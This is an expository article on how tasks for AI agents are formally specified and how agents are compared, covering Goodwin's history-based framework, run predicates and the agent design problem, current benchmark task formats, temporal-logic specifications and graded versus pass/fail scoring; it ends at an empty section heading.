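# Specifying tasks for agents and comparing agents under the same conditions

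## What an agent, an environment and a task specification are

A task specification describes what an agent has to accomplish, precisely enough for an observer to tell whether the agent did it. Its three parts are the environment the agent works in, the conditions in which the task may begin, and the rule for judging the result. By the early 1990s, researchers were looking for a general form for such descriptions. Logicians at the time described agents in formal languages that had little to do with the loose vocabulary of robot builders. Developers of AI systems now write many task specifications to find out whether a program can repair software, book a journey or keep a calendar, and whether it does so better than a rival program.

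### Agents and environments

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it continues among AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, defined an agent much more widely, as any entity that somebody created to perform a task, because he wanted one framework for robots, programs that fetch information from databases, and thermostats. A wide definition suits comparison, so here an agent is anything that someone puts into an environment to do a task, and testing is used to find out how intelligent or independent it is.

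A thermostat's environment is everything it senses and acts on, and the rules by which those things change: the room, the heater, the weather outside, and the physics of heat loss. Goodwin counts whatever existed before anyone built the agent as the environment, and whatever the builder added as the agent. Comparing two agents requires this kind of division, because it means replacing one with the other and keeping everything else the same.

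A state is a complete description of the environment, and of the outwardly visible part of the agent, at one instant. It includes rates of change, since predicting where a thrown ball will be a moment later requires knowing its velocity as well as its position. Because the description is complete, the next state depends only on the present state and what the agent does now.

An action is something the agent does. The thermostat has two actions, switching the heater on and switching it off. Goodwin distinguishes the command that an agent's controller issues from its effect on the world, because the same command has a different effect when a fuse has blown.

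A history is the sequence of outwardly observable states from start to end. Goodwin calls it a chronicle and treats it as a series of samples, like those on an audio CD, which approximate the music well enough if they are close enough together. A reading every ten seconds gives a usable history of a heated room, but a reading every six hours would miss most of what the thermostat did. The history doesn't include the thermostat's inner workings, so we can judge the thermostat without guessing at them.

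A coding agent fits the same scheme, with more parts. Its environment is usually a container, an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs that any suitable machine can rebuild from a recipe. The state consists of the files, the installed software and the running processes. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which some developers call a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and controls when it stops. It sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools, the model replies with a request such as running a command, and the harness runs the command in the container and returns the output. This loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds.

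Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, a study of how to train models inside harnesses, write one round of the loop as an equation:

(Wₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) = H(Wₜ, cₜ, aₜ)

Here W is the workspace (the files and services the agent can change), c is the record the harness keeps of the work so far, a is the model's action, o is what the model sees next, and H is the harness. The model contributes only a, and all its information about the workspace passes through H, so the history depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that a test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together, which means that the same model in two harnesses counts as two agents.

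Researchers use the word "agent" in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, publishes results for pairs of a model and an "agent", by which it means the harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests "configurations", each of which includes the exact version of the model's numerical weights, the server that runs it, the harness, the tools, the resource limits and the device. The label that identifies a task includes none of these details, so that nobody mistakes a new model for a new task.

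An attempt is one execution of one task by one agent; many developers call it a "trial". The checker is the program, person or model that carries out the evaluation, also known as a grader, scorer or verifier. In an illustrative task from Anthropic, a coding agent has to fix a security hole that lets users log in with an empty password, and part of the checker is a pair of tests that check whether the system rejects an empty password and a missing one. A reference solution is a known solution to the task, which shows at least that the task is possible. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a common procedure for running and scoring them.

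Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript of an attempt, which holds everything the agent wrote and every tool it called, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the traveller cares about the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### The three parts of a specification

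Goodwin requires every task specification to contain an environment, a set of possible initial conditions, and a method of evaluating performance. In his example, a thermostat must keep a room between 20 and 22 degrees Celsius. Changing any of the three parts of the specification would make this a different task.

Suppose we change the environment by moving the thermostat from a north-facing room to one with a large south window, where the afternoon sun alone can push the temperature past 22 degrees. The thermostat can only switch a heater on and off, so on sunny days it now can't do a task that it managed every day in the old room.

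Or suppose only the initial conditions change, so that the room may start at 15 degrees instead of between 20 and 22. Read strictly, the task is then impossible for any agent, because the temperature starts out of bounds. The author would have to change the requirement, for example to reaching 20 degrees within an hour and staying within the limits afterwards.

Goodwin gives a variant of the task that changes the evaluation, requiring that the temperature not exceed 22 degrees for more than three minutes at a time. A thermostat that lets the room drift to 22.4 degrees for two minutes fails the original task but meets the new upper limit, even though the room, the thermostat and the history are the same in both cases.

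Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's text terminal, such as configuring a server or training a small model. Its version numbers distinguish changes to the environment from changes to the evaluation. Under a rule adopted with version 4.0 in August 2026, a change to the environment, the instruction, the tools or the resources raises the first digit, and every agent must run again. A change to the checker raises the middle digit, and the maintainers only regrade the old attempts. A change to the documentation or other metadata raises the last digit, and the old results stand. Agents must run again in a new environment because it produces new histories, whereas a new evaluation gives new verdicts on existing histories, provided that somebody kept them. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has kept the part the checker needs by saving the agent's output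 files when an attempt ends and loading them into a separate container where the checker runs.

### How benchmarks write tasks today

A Terminal-Bench task is a folder, and the benchmark runs on software called Harbor. According to Harbor's documentation, *Overview*, the folder contains a text file with the instruction, a subfolder that defines the container, a subfolder with a test script, and a settings file. It may also contain a reference solution, which a dummy agent can execute to confirm that the task is solvable and the tests work. For each attempt, Harbor starts the container and gives the agent the instruction. When the agent has finished, Harbor copies the tests into the container and runs them, and the test script writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

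The order of these steps guards against a mistake that was possible in the older format. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, task authors sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container image, where an agent could have read the answers. The older format also allowed only a yes-or-no result, while the current one accepts fractions and multiple numbers. The settings file fixes the resources, which in the sample in Harbor's *Task Structure* are 120 seconds for the agent, one processor, about two gigabytes of memory and internet access. Real tasks allow more. For example, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench set a uniform time limit of eight hours.

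Research papers tend to write the same content as a list of symbols. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 tasks for personal assistants that work with real calendars, email, notes and files. It defines a task as (q, E₀, G, R, V): a prompt, an initial environment, a target final state, a scoring rubric, and an executable verifier. At the start the agent sees only q and E₀. The other three stay hidden so that it cannot work backwards from the answer. G stands for a set of acceptable final states, since there is usually more than one way to leave a calendar in good order, and an agent succeeds if its history ends in one of those states.

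Judging by the final state is convenient, but it limits which tasks can be specified. The thermostat's task cannot be specified this way unless the environment logs its own temperatures, because the temperature at midnight does not show what it was at noon. Rules of conduct have the same problem. In one travel task, Zhu and colleagues forbid the agent to hold two tickets for the same leg at any point. Cancelling one later removes the duplicate from the final state but does not undo the violation, so their checker also reads a log of events.

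In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted 233 tasks from 22 older benchmarks to a single format with six entries: an instruction, an initial workspace, a set of tools, a contract, a scorer and a time limit. The contract lists the files that the agent must leave behind and pairs each with a validity test that returns 0 or 1. The product of these results is 1 if every file exists and passes its test, and 0 otherwise. The scorer then assigns a number between 0 and 1 using fixed rules, a language model's judgment, or a weighted mixture of the two.

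*ClawGym II* has the shortest definition, an instruction paired with an initial workspace. This pair leaves out the evaluation, which is still needed, and Song and colleagues add afterwards that a reward comes from either deterministic rules or a stronger model with a rubric. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, comes closest to the three-part form with a description, an initial environment and a verifier. The verifier checks whether the requested changes happened and whether anything changed that should have stayed the same.

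In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), unlike in most of these benchmarks, the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Its 200 tasks simulate everyday projects, such as a family trip or a rental dispute, over a median of 29 days. Each task consists of an initial world state, a timeline of events, a selection from 22 simulated services, a description of the user with background files, and a list of weighted checks. Some events reach the agent as messages. Another 1,483 across the benchmark change the world silently, for instance by delaying a flight, and an agent discovers them only if it looks again. In the three-part form, the timeline belongs to the environment, as one of the rules by which the state changes, much as the thermostat's room cools whether or not the thermostat acts. Some checks apply during the simulated weeks and others at the end, so the score depends on the history as well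 as the final state.

| Format | Environment | Starting state | Evaluation | Further entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench folder | Container | One, built from a recipe | Test script that writes a number | Instruction, time and machine limits, optional reference solution |
| STAGE-Claw | Real desktop applications | One, rebuilt for each attempt | Target state, rubric, verifier | Prompt |
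| OmniStepBench | Shared workspace software | One initial workspace | Required files and scorer | Instruction, tools, time limit |
| ClawGym II | Isolated workspace | One initial workspace | Rules or rubric, outside the definition | Instruction |
| VibeLifeBench | Simulated services and event timeline | One initial world state | Weighted checks | User description and background files |

The most conspicuous addition that current formats make to the three-part form is the instruction. A thermostat doesn't need one because its designer built it for a single task. A general-purpose agent could do thousands of different things in the same container, so it has to be told which of them somebody wants. The instruction is therefore a second description of the task, alongside the evaluation, and the two can differ. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this problem. If a task asks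 for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, an agent can follow the instruction perfectly and still fail.

Papers differ on where tools belong. Goodwin counts an agent's sensors and effectors as parts of the agent. Liang and colleagues put the tools in the initial environment, Liu and colleagues list them separately, and Zhu and colleagues list them twice, once in the task specification and once in the configuration under test. If tools are part of the agent, better tools are a legitimate reason for a better score, but if they are part of the task, two agents with different tools have not attempted the same task.

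Budgets fit fairly easily into the older form. A deadline can be part of the evaluation, so that only histories that reach the goal in time count. Goodwin gives the example of having until 5 p.m. to stack one block on another. Limits on memory or processors are properties of the machine, so they belong to the environment when the agent works on that machine.

The general form allows a set of initial states, but all five formats in the table fix a single one. Liang and colleagues test for this by rebuilding each environment twice and comparing the copies. A fixed start makes attempts repeatable, but success from one state is weak evidence about the others. For example, a thermostat with a broken switch that never turns the heater on will pass its test on a mild day.

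Some benchmarks recover the set in other ways. In *VeriWorld*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) write one specification for a whole family of three-dimensional puzzles, such as finding the way out of a maze, and a program generates a different instance from each integer. One of their comparisons used 30 mazes. Zhu and colleagues run twelve of their tasks in two versions that look identical to the agent up to a critical moment. For example, the agent submits a booking and gets an unclear reply, but the booking went through in only one of the versions. An agent that always tries again will buy a second ticket if the booking went through, and an agent that never checks will end up without a ticket if it didn't. A test with only one version would therefore miss one of these bad habits.

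Researchers disagree about whether to score an attempt as pass/fail or with a number for how well the agent did. They also disagree about what must be the same before a gap in scores counts as a difference between agents: the starting states and chance events, the machines, time and money, the harness, or even the tasks.

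## Tasks defined by a yes/no criterion

A yes/no criterion sorts histories into those that count as doing the task and those that don't. Goodwin identifies the criterion with the set of histories that count. On this view, "keep the room between 20 and 22 degrees from midnight to midnight" is the set of all one-day temperature records that stay within those limits, and the thermostat does the task if it produces any one of them.

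A yes/no criterion can express any requirement that an observer can check, because the histories that meet the requirement form a set. Requirements also combine without arithmetic, since the histories that meet two of them are the overlap of two sets. Trade-offs can enter as limits, such as a deadline or a maximum price, so whoever specifies the task never has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one euro. A scheme that gives every history a number requires such decisions. Leuştean (2024), in the lecture notes *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, lists this difficulty among the problems of numeric scores, noting that they are sometimes hard to define and that people don't think about tasks in such terms.

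### The set of desired histories

Goodwin wrote his framework in Z, a notation for specifying software with sets and logic. The framework's basic unit is the state as defined earlier, which he calls an external state. Physical law rules out some combinations of world and agent, such as those that put two things in the same place at once, so each environment includes a list of the external states that can occur. A statement such as "block A is on block B" stands for the set of external states in which it is true.

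The environment also includes a function that represents the laws of nature:

next external state = consequence(external state, interaction)

The interaction is the influence the agent exerts on the world at that instant, such as a push of a certain force on a block. A push with the left hand and an equal push with the right hand are the same interaction. The function returns exactly one next state, because Goodwin stores the outcomes of future chance events in a hidden part of the present state. A history is possible in an environment if each state follows from the one before under some interaction. For example, a history is not possible if a block rises from the table while the robot's arm is across the room.

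For a yes/no task, the evaluation is a set D of desired histories, and Goodwin places three limits on it. First, every history in D must be possible in the environment. Second, each must begin in one of the task's initial states. Third, D can't include one history and exclude another that differs only in hidden state. For example, suppose an agent has to bet on a coin toss, and two histories both stop just before the coin lands. The coin is about to land heads in one and tails in the other, but no observer could tell them apart, so D must include both or neither.

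The agent supplies the interactions. At each tick of the clock its sensors turn the external state into a signal, its controller turns the signal and the contents of its memory into a command, and its effectors turn the command into an interaction. The consequence function then gives the next state. Since every step is a function, an agent that starts in a given state produces exactly one history, and this history has no end. The histories in D are finite, so Goodwin compares them with opening stretches of the endless one. Writing I for the set of initial states and h(w) for the history that the agent produces from state w, the agent is successful if

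for every w in I: some opening stretch of h(w) belongs to D

The word "every" makes this a strict standard. The thermostat with the broken switch is not successful if I contains a cold day.

The formula doesn't refer to the agent's beliefs or intentions. Goodwin took this restriction from behavioural psychology, and he illustrates it with the task of going outside to find out whether it is raining. An observer may watch the agent go out and get wet, but can't tell from this whether the agent has concluded that it is raining. He therefore changes the task to one an observer can check, in which the agent must go outside and open its umbrella if it is raining.

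The new version only works if the initial states include both wet and dry weather. If it rains in every initial state, an agent that always opens its umbrella succeeds without detecting anything. An agent may also succeed in an unusual way, such as by copying a neighbour. If the neighbour is sometimes away, the initial states can include those days, and the copying agent will fail on them. If copying works in every permitted state, the copying agent and one that checks the weather itself are equally successful by this definition. Someone who cares about the difference has to add an initial state where copying fails, or require some further behaviour.

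The drawback of this restriction is that it changes the task. A person who wanted to know about the weather now has to infer it from an umbrella. Task designers make the same kind of change when they require an AI agent to write its conclusion to a file so that a checker can read it.

### Achievement, deadlines, maintenance and observation

A task of achievement requires the agent to bring about some condition. For stacking block A on block B, D contains every possible history that starts in an initial state and ends with A on B. There are infinitely many such histories because the agent may take any number of moves. Adding a deadline removes those that end too late. A task of maintenance, such as the thermostat's, requires a condition to hold throughout. In a task of observation, such as the umbrella task, D contains histories in which the agent's actions match what it could have observed.

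If a task requires an agent to achieve a goal but sets no deadline, an observer can never declare that an inactive agent has failed, because it might still start. Even if the agent is active, watching it may not show whether it will succeed. Goodwin cites a 1987 result by the planning researcher David Chapman that whether such an agent will ever reach its goal is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

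Computer scientists call a program partially correct if it never outputs a wrong result, and totally correct if it also always stops with a result. Goodwin similarly calls an agent partially successful if it never does anything wrong, and totally successful if it also finishes the task. He uses "successful" alone to mean totally successful. Benchmarks avoid the problem of agents that never finish by setting time limits. These turn every achievement task into a deadline task, so an agent that hasn't finished when time runs out has failed.

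Maintenance tasks reveal a flaw in the definition of success. Goodwin describes the thermostat's task as the set D of all histories in which the temperature stays between 20 and 22 degrees. His finite histories can be as short as one sample. If the room starts at 21 degrees, the history containing only that sample belongs to D, and the full history begins with it whatever the agent does next. Every agent is therefore successful, even one that goes on to heat the room to 40 degrees.

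The simplest repair is a fixed end time. If D contains only histories that last a full 24 hours, a single good sample no longer qualifies. For a thermostat that should work indefinitely, one could instead require every opening stretch, not just one, to stay within the limits. That rule doesn't suit the stacking task, where every agent would fail at the first sample because the blocks start apart.

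Achievement and maintenance tasks need opposite rules because they differ in which outcome can be known before the task ends. Success at an achievement task is final as soon as the agent reaches the goal, but an agent that hasn't reached it may still do so. The reverse is true of maintenance tasks, where failure is final as soon as it happens and success isn't certain until the task ends. A fixed end time lets an evaluator decide whether the agent succeeded at either kind of task.

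### Capable and perceptive agents

When an agent fails, its builder wants to know which part to replace. Goodwin defines two properties for this purpose, and both depend on the existence of some other agent that succeeds.

- An agent is capable if some successful agent for the same task has the same effectors.
- An agent is perceptive if some successful agent for the same task has the same effectors and the same sensors.

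An agent is capable if it would succeed with the right sensors and the right controller. It is perceptive if it would succeed with its existing sensors and the right controller. Every successful agent is therefore perceptive, and every perceptive agent is capable.

Goodwin ties perceptiveness to an agent's effectors as well as its sensors because the effectors determine what the agent needs to notice. A large tank driving from one place to another can ignore bushes, but a small robot that could get tangled in them has to detect them. His second reason is practical, since robot builders usually choose the effectors first and then look for sensors to control them.

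For a coding agent, the effectors are the tools that change files and start programs, and the sensors are the tools that return text. Suppose the task is to repair a server's settings. If the harness doesn't let the agent write to the folder with those settings, the agent isn't capable, and a better model won't help. If the harness allows writing but cuts off every error message before the line that identifies the fault, the agent may be capable without being perceptive.

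These definitions consider every possible controller, including one that already contains the answer. Suppose a task has a single initial state and involves no chance events. If the effectors are adequate, some fixed list of commands will do the task, and a controller that issues this list will succeed even with the sensors disconnected. Every capable agent then counts as perceptive, so there is no distinction between the two properties. A set of initial states restores the distinction, because an agent that can't see which state it is in can't choose the right list. The benchmark formats compared earlier each fix one initial state, so a harness with poor sensors may count as perceptive even though a real model, which doesn't know the answer in advance, would fail with it.

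Goodwin also tried to define "reactive", a word roboticists used for agents that respond quickly and appropriately to events. Under a yes/no criterion, he could define it only as a synonym for "successful", because an agent that does the task has by definition responded quickly enough. The word has a separate meaning in his framework only when histories have numeric values.

### A predicate on runs

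Wooldridge (2000) used a different formal model in *The computational complexity of agent design problems* to ask when a successful agent exists. He later included this kind of model in a textbook on multi-agent systems. Leuştean's notes and Payne's (2013) lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents*, are based on that textbook.

Leuştean defines an environment as a triple (E, e₀, τ), where E is a finite set of states and e₀ is the initial state. A run is a sequence that alternates between states and actions, e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, e₂, .... The function τ takes a run that ends with an action and returns the set of possible next states. Only one of them will occur, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent is a function that takes a run that ends with a state and returns an action. The task is a predicate Ψ that assigns 1 to a run that accomplishes the task and 0 to any other run.

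This differs from Goodwin's framework in what an author can specify. A run includes the actions, so an author can forbid a particular command even if it leaves no visible trace. What happens next may depend on the whole run so far, whereas Goodwin requires the present state to contain everything relevant. The single starting state is only a slight restriction, because an author who wants several initial states can let τ return all of them after a first action that has no other effect.

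The predicate applies to runs that have ended. This avoids Goodwin's problem with one-sample histories only if the agent can't decide when a run ends. In Leuştean's version, the agent can end a run by choosing to do nothing. An agent that stops immediately at e₀ therefore succeeds at every maintenance task where e₀ isn't a bad state, because it has completed a run without entering one. In Payne's version, a run ends when τ returns no further states, so only the environment can end it.

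Runs that never end cause the reverse problem. An agent that walks in circles forever has no completed runs, so all its completed runs trivially satisfy Ψ. The definitions work as intended if the environment stops every run at a fixed time, as benchmarks with a time limit do.

Since one agent can now have many runs in the same environment, the verdict on a run is not yet a verdict on the agent. Leuştean gives three ways to get from one to the other. Under the pessimistic definition, an agent succeeds only if all its possible runs satisfy Ψ. Under the optimistic definition, one such run is enough. The probabilistic definition replaces the verdict with the probability that a run will satisfy Ψ, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the agent's successful runs:

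P(Ψ | Ag, Env) = Σ P(r | Ag, Env), over the runs r with Ψ(r) = 1

In an example from Payne's slides, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal square and plans to move up twice and then right three times. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. All five moves go as intended with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.32768. The robot may also reach the goal by slipping onto a different route, with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.8, or 0.00008. Its total probability of success is therefore 0.32776, so it succeeds under the optimistic definition but fails under the pessimistic one.

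With a time limit, every robot on this grid fails under the pessimistic definition, because an unlucky series of slips can keep any of them in the starting corner until time runs out. This definition is a reasonable standard for an agent that controls something dangerous, but it can't show that one robot arrives far more often than another. The optimistic definition is useful mainly for finding out whether a task is possible. Only the probability of success is informative for comparing agents that sometimes fail, and it still uses a yes/no criterion for each run.

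Most tasks in this literature have a predicate that depends only on which states occur. An achievement task has a set G of good states, and Ψ(r) = 1 if at least one of them occurs in the run r. A maintenance task has a set B of bad states, and Ψ(r) = 1 if none of them occurs. A task can also combine the two by requiring the agent to reach a state in G while avoiding all states in B.

Leuştean describes both kinds of task as games against the environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds with one of the possible states, and the agent wins if it can guarantee reaching a state in G, or avoiding every state in B, whatever the responses are. The comparison fits because the pessimistic definition counts every possible response, including the worst one for the agent, even though real environments are not usually adversarial.

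### Deciding whether a successful agent exists

The game lets a designer ask, before building anything, whether any agent can succeed at a task. Wooldridge calls this the agent design problem, and he proved that its general form is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, with no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

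The difficulty arises because actions and responses alternate. A successful agent exists if there is a first action, a second action for each possible response to the first, and so on, such that the run ends well whatever the responses are. The number of combinations of actions and responses grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Wooldridge tried to restrict the problem to environments whose runs are short relative to the number of states and actions. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart argues that this restriction doesn't make sense as stated. He replaces it with an explicit limit on the number of actions in a run and reports that the original proofs essentially still hold.

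He also found that most versions of the problem stay hard even in very small environments. His proof for achievement tasks needs only three states and two actions. Such an environment can still be complicated because τ depends on the whole run, and even two actions allow more than a million different sequences in twenty steps.

Stewart considers short runs unrealistic for maintenance tasks. An internet search should finish quickly, but a program that crawls the web should never gain access to data it isn't cleared to see. He therefore allows exponentially longer runs for maintenance, and the hardest versions then require memory that grows exponentially with the input.

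If runs have no limit, the problem becomes undecidable. For achievement tasks, a program can search through longer and longer plans and will eventually find a successful one if one exists, but otherwise the search may go on forever. No program can do even this for maintenance tasks, because an agent that avoids trouble forever does not correspond to any finite plan that a search could find.

Wooldridge and Dunne, in *Optimistic and disjunctive agent design problems*, extended the question to other types of task. The optimistic version requires only that the agent have some chance of reaching a goal state. The combined version requires it to reach a goal while keeping some condition true throughout. The disjunctive version offers several goals, each with its own condition, and on every run the agent must reach one of the goals while keeping that goal's condition true. The goal can differ from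 run to run.

These results concern the worst case. The problem is much easier if the next state depends only on the present state and the action, as in Goodwin's framework, and the environment is given as an explicit list of states. An algorithm can then work backwards from the goal. It marks the goal states, then repeatedly marks every state in which some action can lead only to marked states, until there are none left to mark. A successful agent exists if and only if the starting state is marked. The computation grows only moderately with the number of states, but a container full of files has far too many possible states to list.

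The same obstacle applies to Goodwin's two properties. Deciding whether an agent is capable requires deciding whether some agent with the same effectors would succeed, which is the agent design problem again. In practice, people establish capability with a reference solution that runs through the same tools as the agent, which proves that those tools are sufficient. If nobody has a solution, even a long series of failures doesn't prove that the tools are inadequate.

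Checking a single run is much easier than any of this, because the checker only has to evaluate Ψ on a history that has already happened, without considering what other agents might have done.

### Writing an infinite set as a formula

Goodwin offered D as a way of thinking about tasks, not as something to write out or store in a computer. The set can contain infinitely many histories, each with unlimited detail. Temporal logic provides a finite description. Amir Pnueli introduced its most common form, linear temporal logic, to computer science in 1977. Its formulas combine simple statements that are true or false at each moment with operators that relate different moments.

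Consider an agent that buys train tickets and must not charge the user's card before the user has approved the purchase. One formula covers this:

¬charged U approved

In the formula ¬charge U approve, the sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". According to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), a paper on training agents to follow such formulas, a formula of this form holds for exactly those histories in which the second statement is true at some time and the first is false at every time before that. If the user approves at step 4 and the agent charges the card at step 9, the history satisfies the formula. If the agent charges the card at step 2 and the user approves at step 4, it doesn't. A history in which neither event happens doesn't satisfy it either, because the formula requires approval to come eventually. An author who only wants to forbid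 unapproved charges would need a slightly different formula.

The set of histories that satisfy the formula is infinite, since approval may come at any step and anything may happen afterwards, but the formula fits on one line. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) calls such a set the formula's "language", and it plays the same role as Goodwin's D.

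Other operators cover the remaining kinds of task. F means "at some time", so F(A on B) specifies the stacking task. G means "at all times", so G(temperature between 20 and 22) specifies the thermostat task. X means "at the next step", and repeating it can express a deadline. For example, "b or X b or X X b" requires b to be true within two steps.

A checker can evaluate the ticket formula without storing the history by using a small machine with three conditions: waiting, satisfied and violated. The machine starts in "waiting" and reads one state at a time. If the purchase has approval, the machine moves to "satisfied" and stays there. If there is a charge but no approval, it moves to "violated" and stays there. Otherwise it stays in "waiting", and a history that ends in that condition fails. Adding the machine's condition to the state of the environment turns a rule about the history into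 a rule about the final state. A benchmark that inspects only final states can therefore enforce an order of events, provided something updates the machine's condition during the run.

Pnueli's logic applies to histories that never end. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) uses a version for finite histories, which suits agents that have to stop. In that version, G means "at all times until the end of the history", so a thermostat can satisfy G(temperature between 20 and 22) with a history containing a single good sample. The checker must therefore apply the formula to the complete record of an attempt, and someone other than the agent must decide when the record ends.

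Developers now use such formulas for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic is now the dominant specification language in research on verifying these agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) treats each tool call as an event with a type and checks the sequence of calls against a formula. The check is deterministic, needs no second model as a judge, and identifies which part of the required procedure the agent broke. The same formula can also block a forbidden call while the agent is working.

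*Toward Safe LLM Agents* objects that standard temporal logic assumes a system either satisfies a property or does not, while safety is a matter of probability for agents whose behaviour varies at random. This is a good argument against giving an agent a single yes/no verdict, but each run can still receive one. Under the probabilistic definition of success, the formula determines which runs count as successes, and the agent's result is the probability of those runs.

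Defining the simple statements inside the formula is harder. Temporal logic makes the order of events exact, but it doesn't define the events themselves. Somebody has to write a program that decides, for every state, whether "approved" is true. If a user answers "sounds fine, but is there a later train?", it isn't clear that they have approved anything. *AgentLTL* notes that connecting the words of an instruction to the terms of a formula remains a problem for automatic translation.

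The difficulty almost disappears in environments where every statement is easy to check by measurement. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) have agents build electrical circuits in the computer game Minecraft. Each task is a tuple (I, s₀, u, φ) of an instruction, an initial world, a stimulus such as pressing a button, and a checker that examines a sequence of states and returns a verdict. Once the agent has built its circuit and stopped, the evaluator presses the button and records, twenty times a second, which lamps are on. Depending on the family of tasks, the lamps must light up simultaneously, follow a list of delays, or stay on for a set time. The checker usually tolerates an error of one tick, or 50 milliseconds.

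In this design, success depends on what the circuit does after the button is pressed, and the agent can work however it chooses. It may press the button itself while building, watch what happens and start again. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, all levelled off at a success rate of about 26%. The largest tasks have 64 lamps, and an attempt that lights 63 of them on time counts as a failure, the same as building nothing.

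## Tasks defined by a graded score

A graded score gives every history a number, with higher numbers for better ways of doing the task. For the Minecraft circuits, the score could be the share of lamps that light up on time. If 63 of 64 lamps did, the score would be about 0.98, and if the agent built nothing, it would be 0. Goodwin introduced numbers because some ways of doing a task are better than others, and agents have to make trade-offs between time, resources and efficiency.

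A yes/no criterion can't rank two agents that both pass or both fail. Suppose two robots have to deliver a parcel within an hour. One always takes 10 minutes and the other always takes 55, so both pass. If the limit is cut to half an hour, only the faster one passes, but a robot that takes 35 minutes gets the same result as one that takes all day. Every time limit has this problem, because the result shows only whether a robot met it.

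Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, state this point exactly for linear temporal logic. If the agents and the environment are deterministic, a formula gives each agent either 0 or 1, so no formula can put three agents in strict order. Chance events or a range of starting states allow finer rankings, because agents can then differ in how often they pass. A 10-minute delivery and a 55-minute delivery still count as equal in such a ranking.

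A graded score can also express any yes/no criterion, since an author can give 1 to the desired histories and 0 to the rest.

### Utility, dominance and expected score

In Goodwin's framework, a graded task has the same environment and initial conditions as a yes/no task, but replaces the set D of desired histories with a utility function u, which assigns an integer to each finite history. As with maintenance tasks, someone has to choose an end time before u can be applied to an agent's history.

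Let h_A(w) be the history that agent A produces from initial state w. Agent A is at least as successful as agent B if

for every w in I: u(h_A(w)) ≥ u(h_B(w))

Goodwin calls this a dominance relation. It requires no probabilities and uses only the order of the two numbers in each state, so it doesn't matter whether 10 is slightly or vastly better than 6. However, dominance is only a partial order, which means it leaves some pairs of agents unranked. For example, an agent that does better than another in 999 states and worse in one does not dominate it. Goodwin concluded that such relations are "generally inadequate for common use", because most agents make trade-offs that help in some situations and hurt in others.

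Numerical scores also allow a separate definition of "reactive". To be at least as reactive as a rival, an agent must dominate it, and its score so far must never be lower than the rival's at the same moment. If two robots both deliver ten parcels by evening, but one is never behind and sometimes ahead, that robot is more reactive.

To rank agents when neither dominates, Goodwin adds a probability distribution over the initial states. An agent's expected score is its score from each state, weighted by the probability of that state:

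expected score of A = Σ P(w) · u(h_A(w)), over the states w in I

Because his initial states include hidden state, a single distribution covers both the starting conditions and the agent's luck. (Whether one agent dominates another therefore depends on how the author models chance.)

Goodwin redefines capability and perceptiveness in the same way. An agent's expected capability is the highest expected score that any agent with the same effectors could reach, and its expected perceptiveness is the highest that any agent with the same effectors and sensors could reach. Suppose a coding agent averages 55 points, the best possible agent with the same tools would average 60, and the best possible agent with the same effectors but any sensors would average 90. A better model can add at most 5 points, so the agent's builder has more to gain from improving what the tools report. Nobody can usually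 calculate these maximums, but the best score anyone has achieved with the same tools gives a lower bound.

### An example with four starting states

Suppose a task has four starting states, and two agents obtain these scores:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Neither agent dominates, since A is better in the first three states and B is better in the fourth. If the fourth state has probability p, A's expected score is 10(1 − p) and B's is 6, so A is ahead only if p is below 0.4. With four equally likely states, A averages 7.5.

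A pass mark can reverse this ranking. With a pass mark of 5, B passes from every state and A from only three, so B has the higher pass rate for any p above zero. With a pass mark of 8, A still passes from three states, but B never passes. At p = 0.5, A then has the higher pass rate even though B has the higher expected score, 6 against 5.

The right comparison depends on what the scores represent. If a score of 0 means that a robot has injured somebody, most people would choose B even when p is small. If it means that a search program has returned nothing and the user has to retype the query, A's better results in the other states may well be worth the occasional failure.

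### Scoring states and scoring runs

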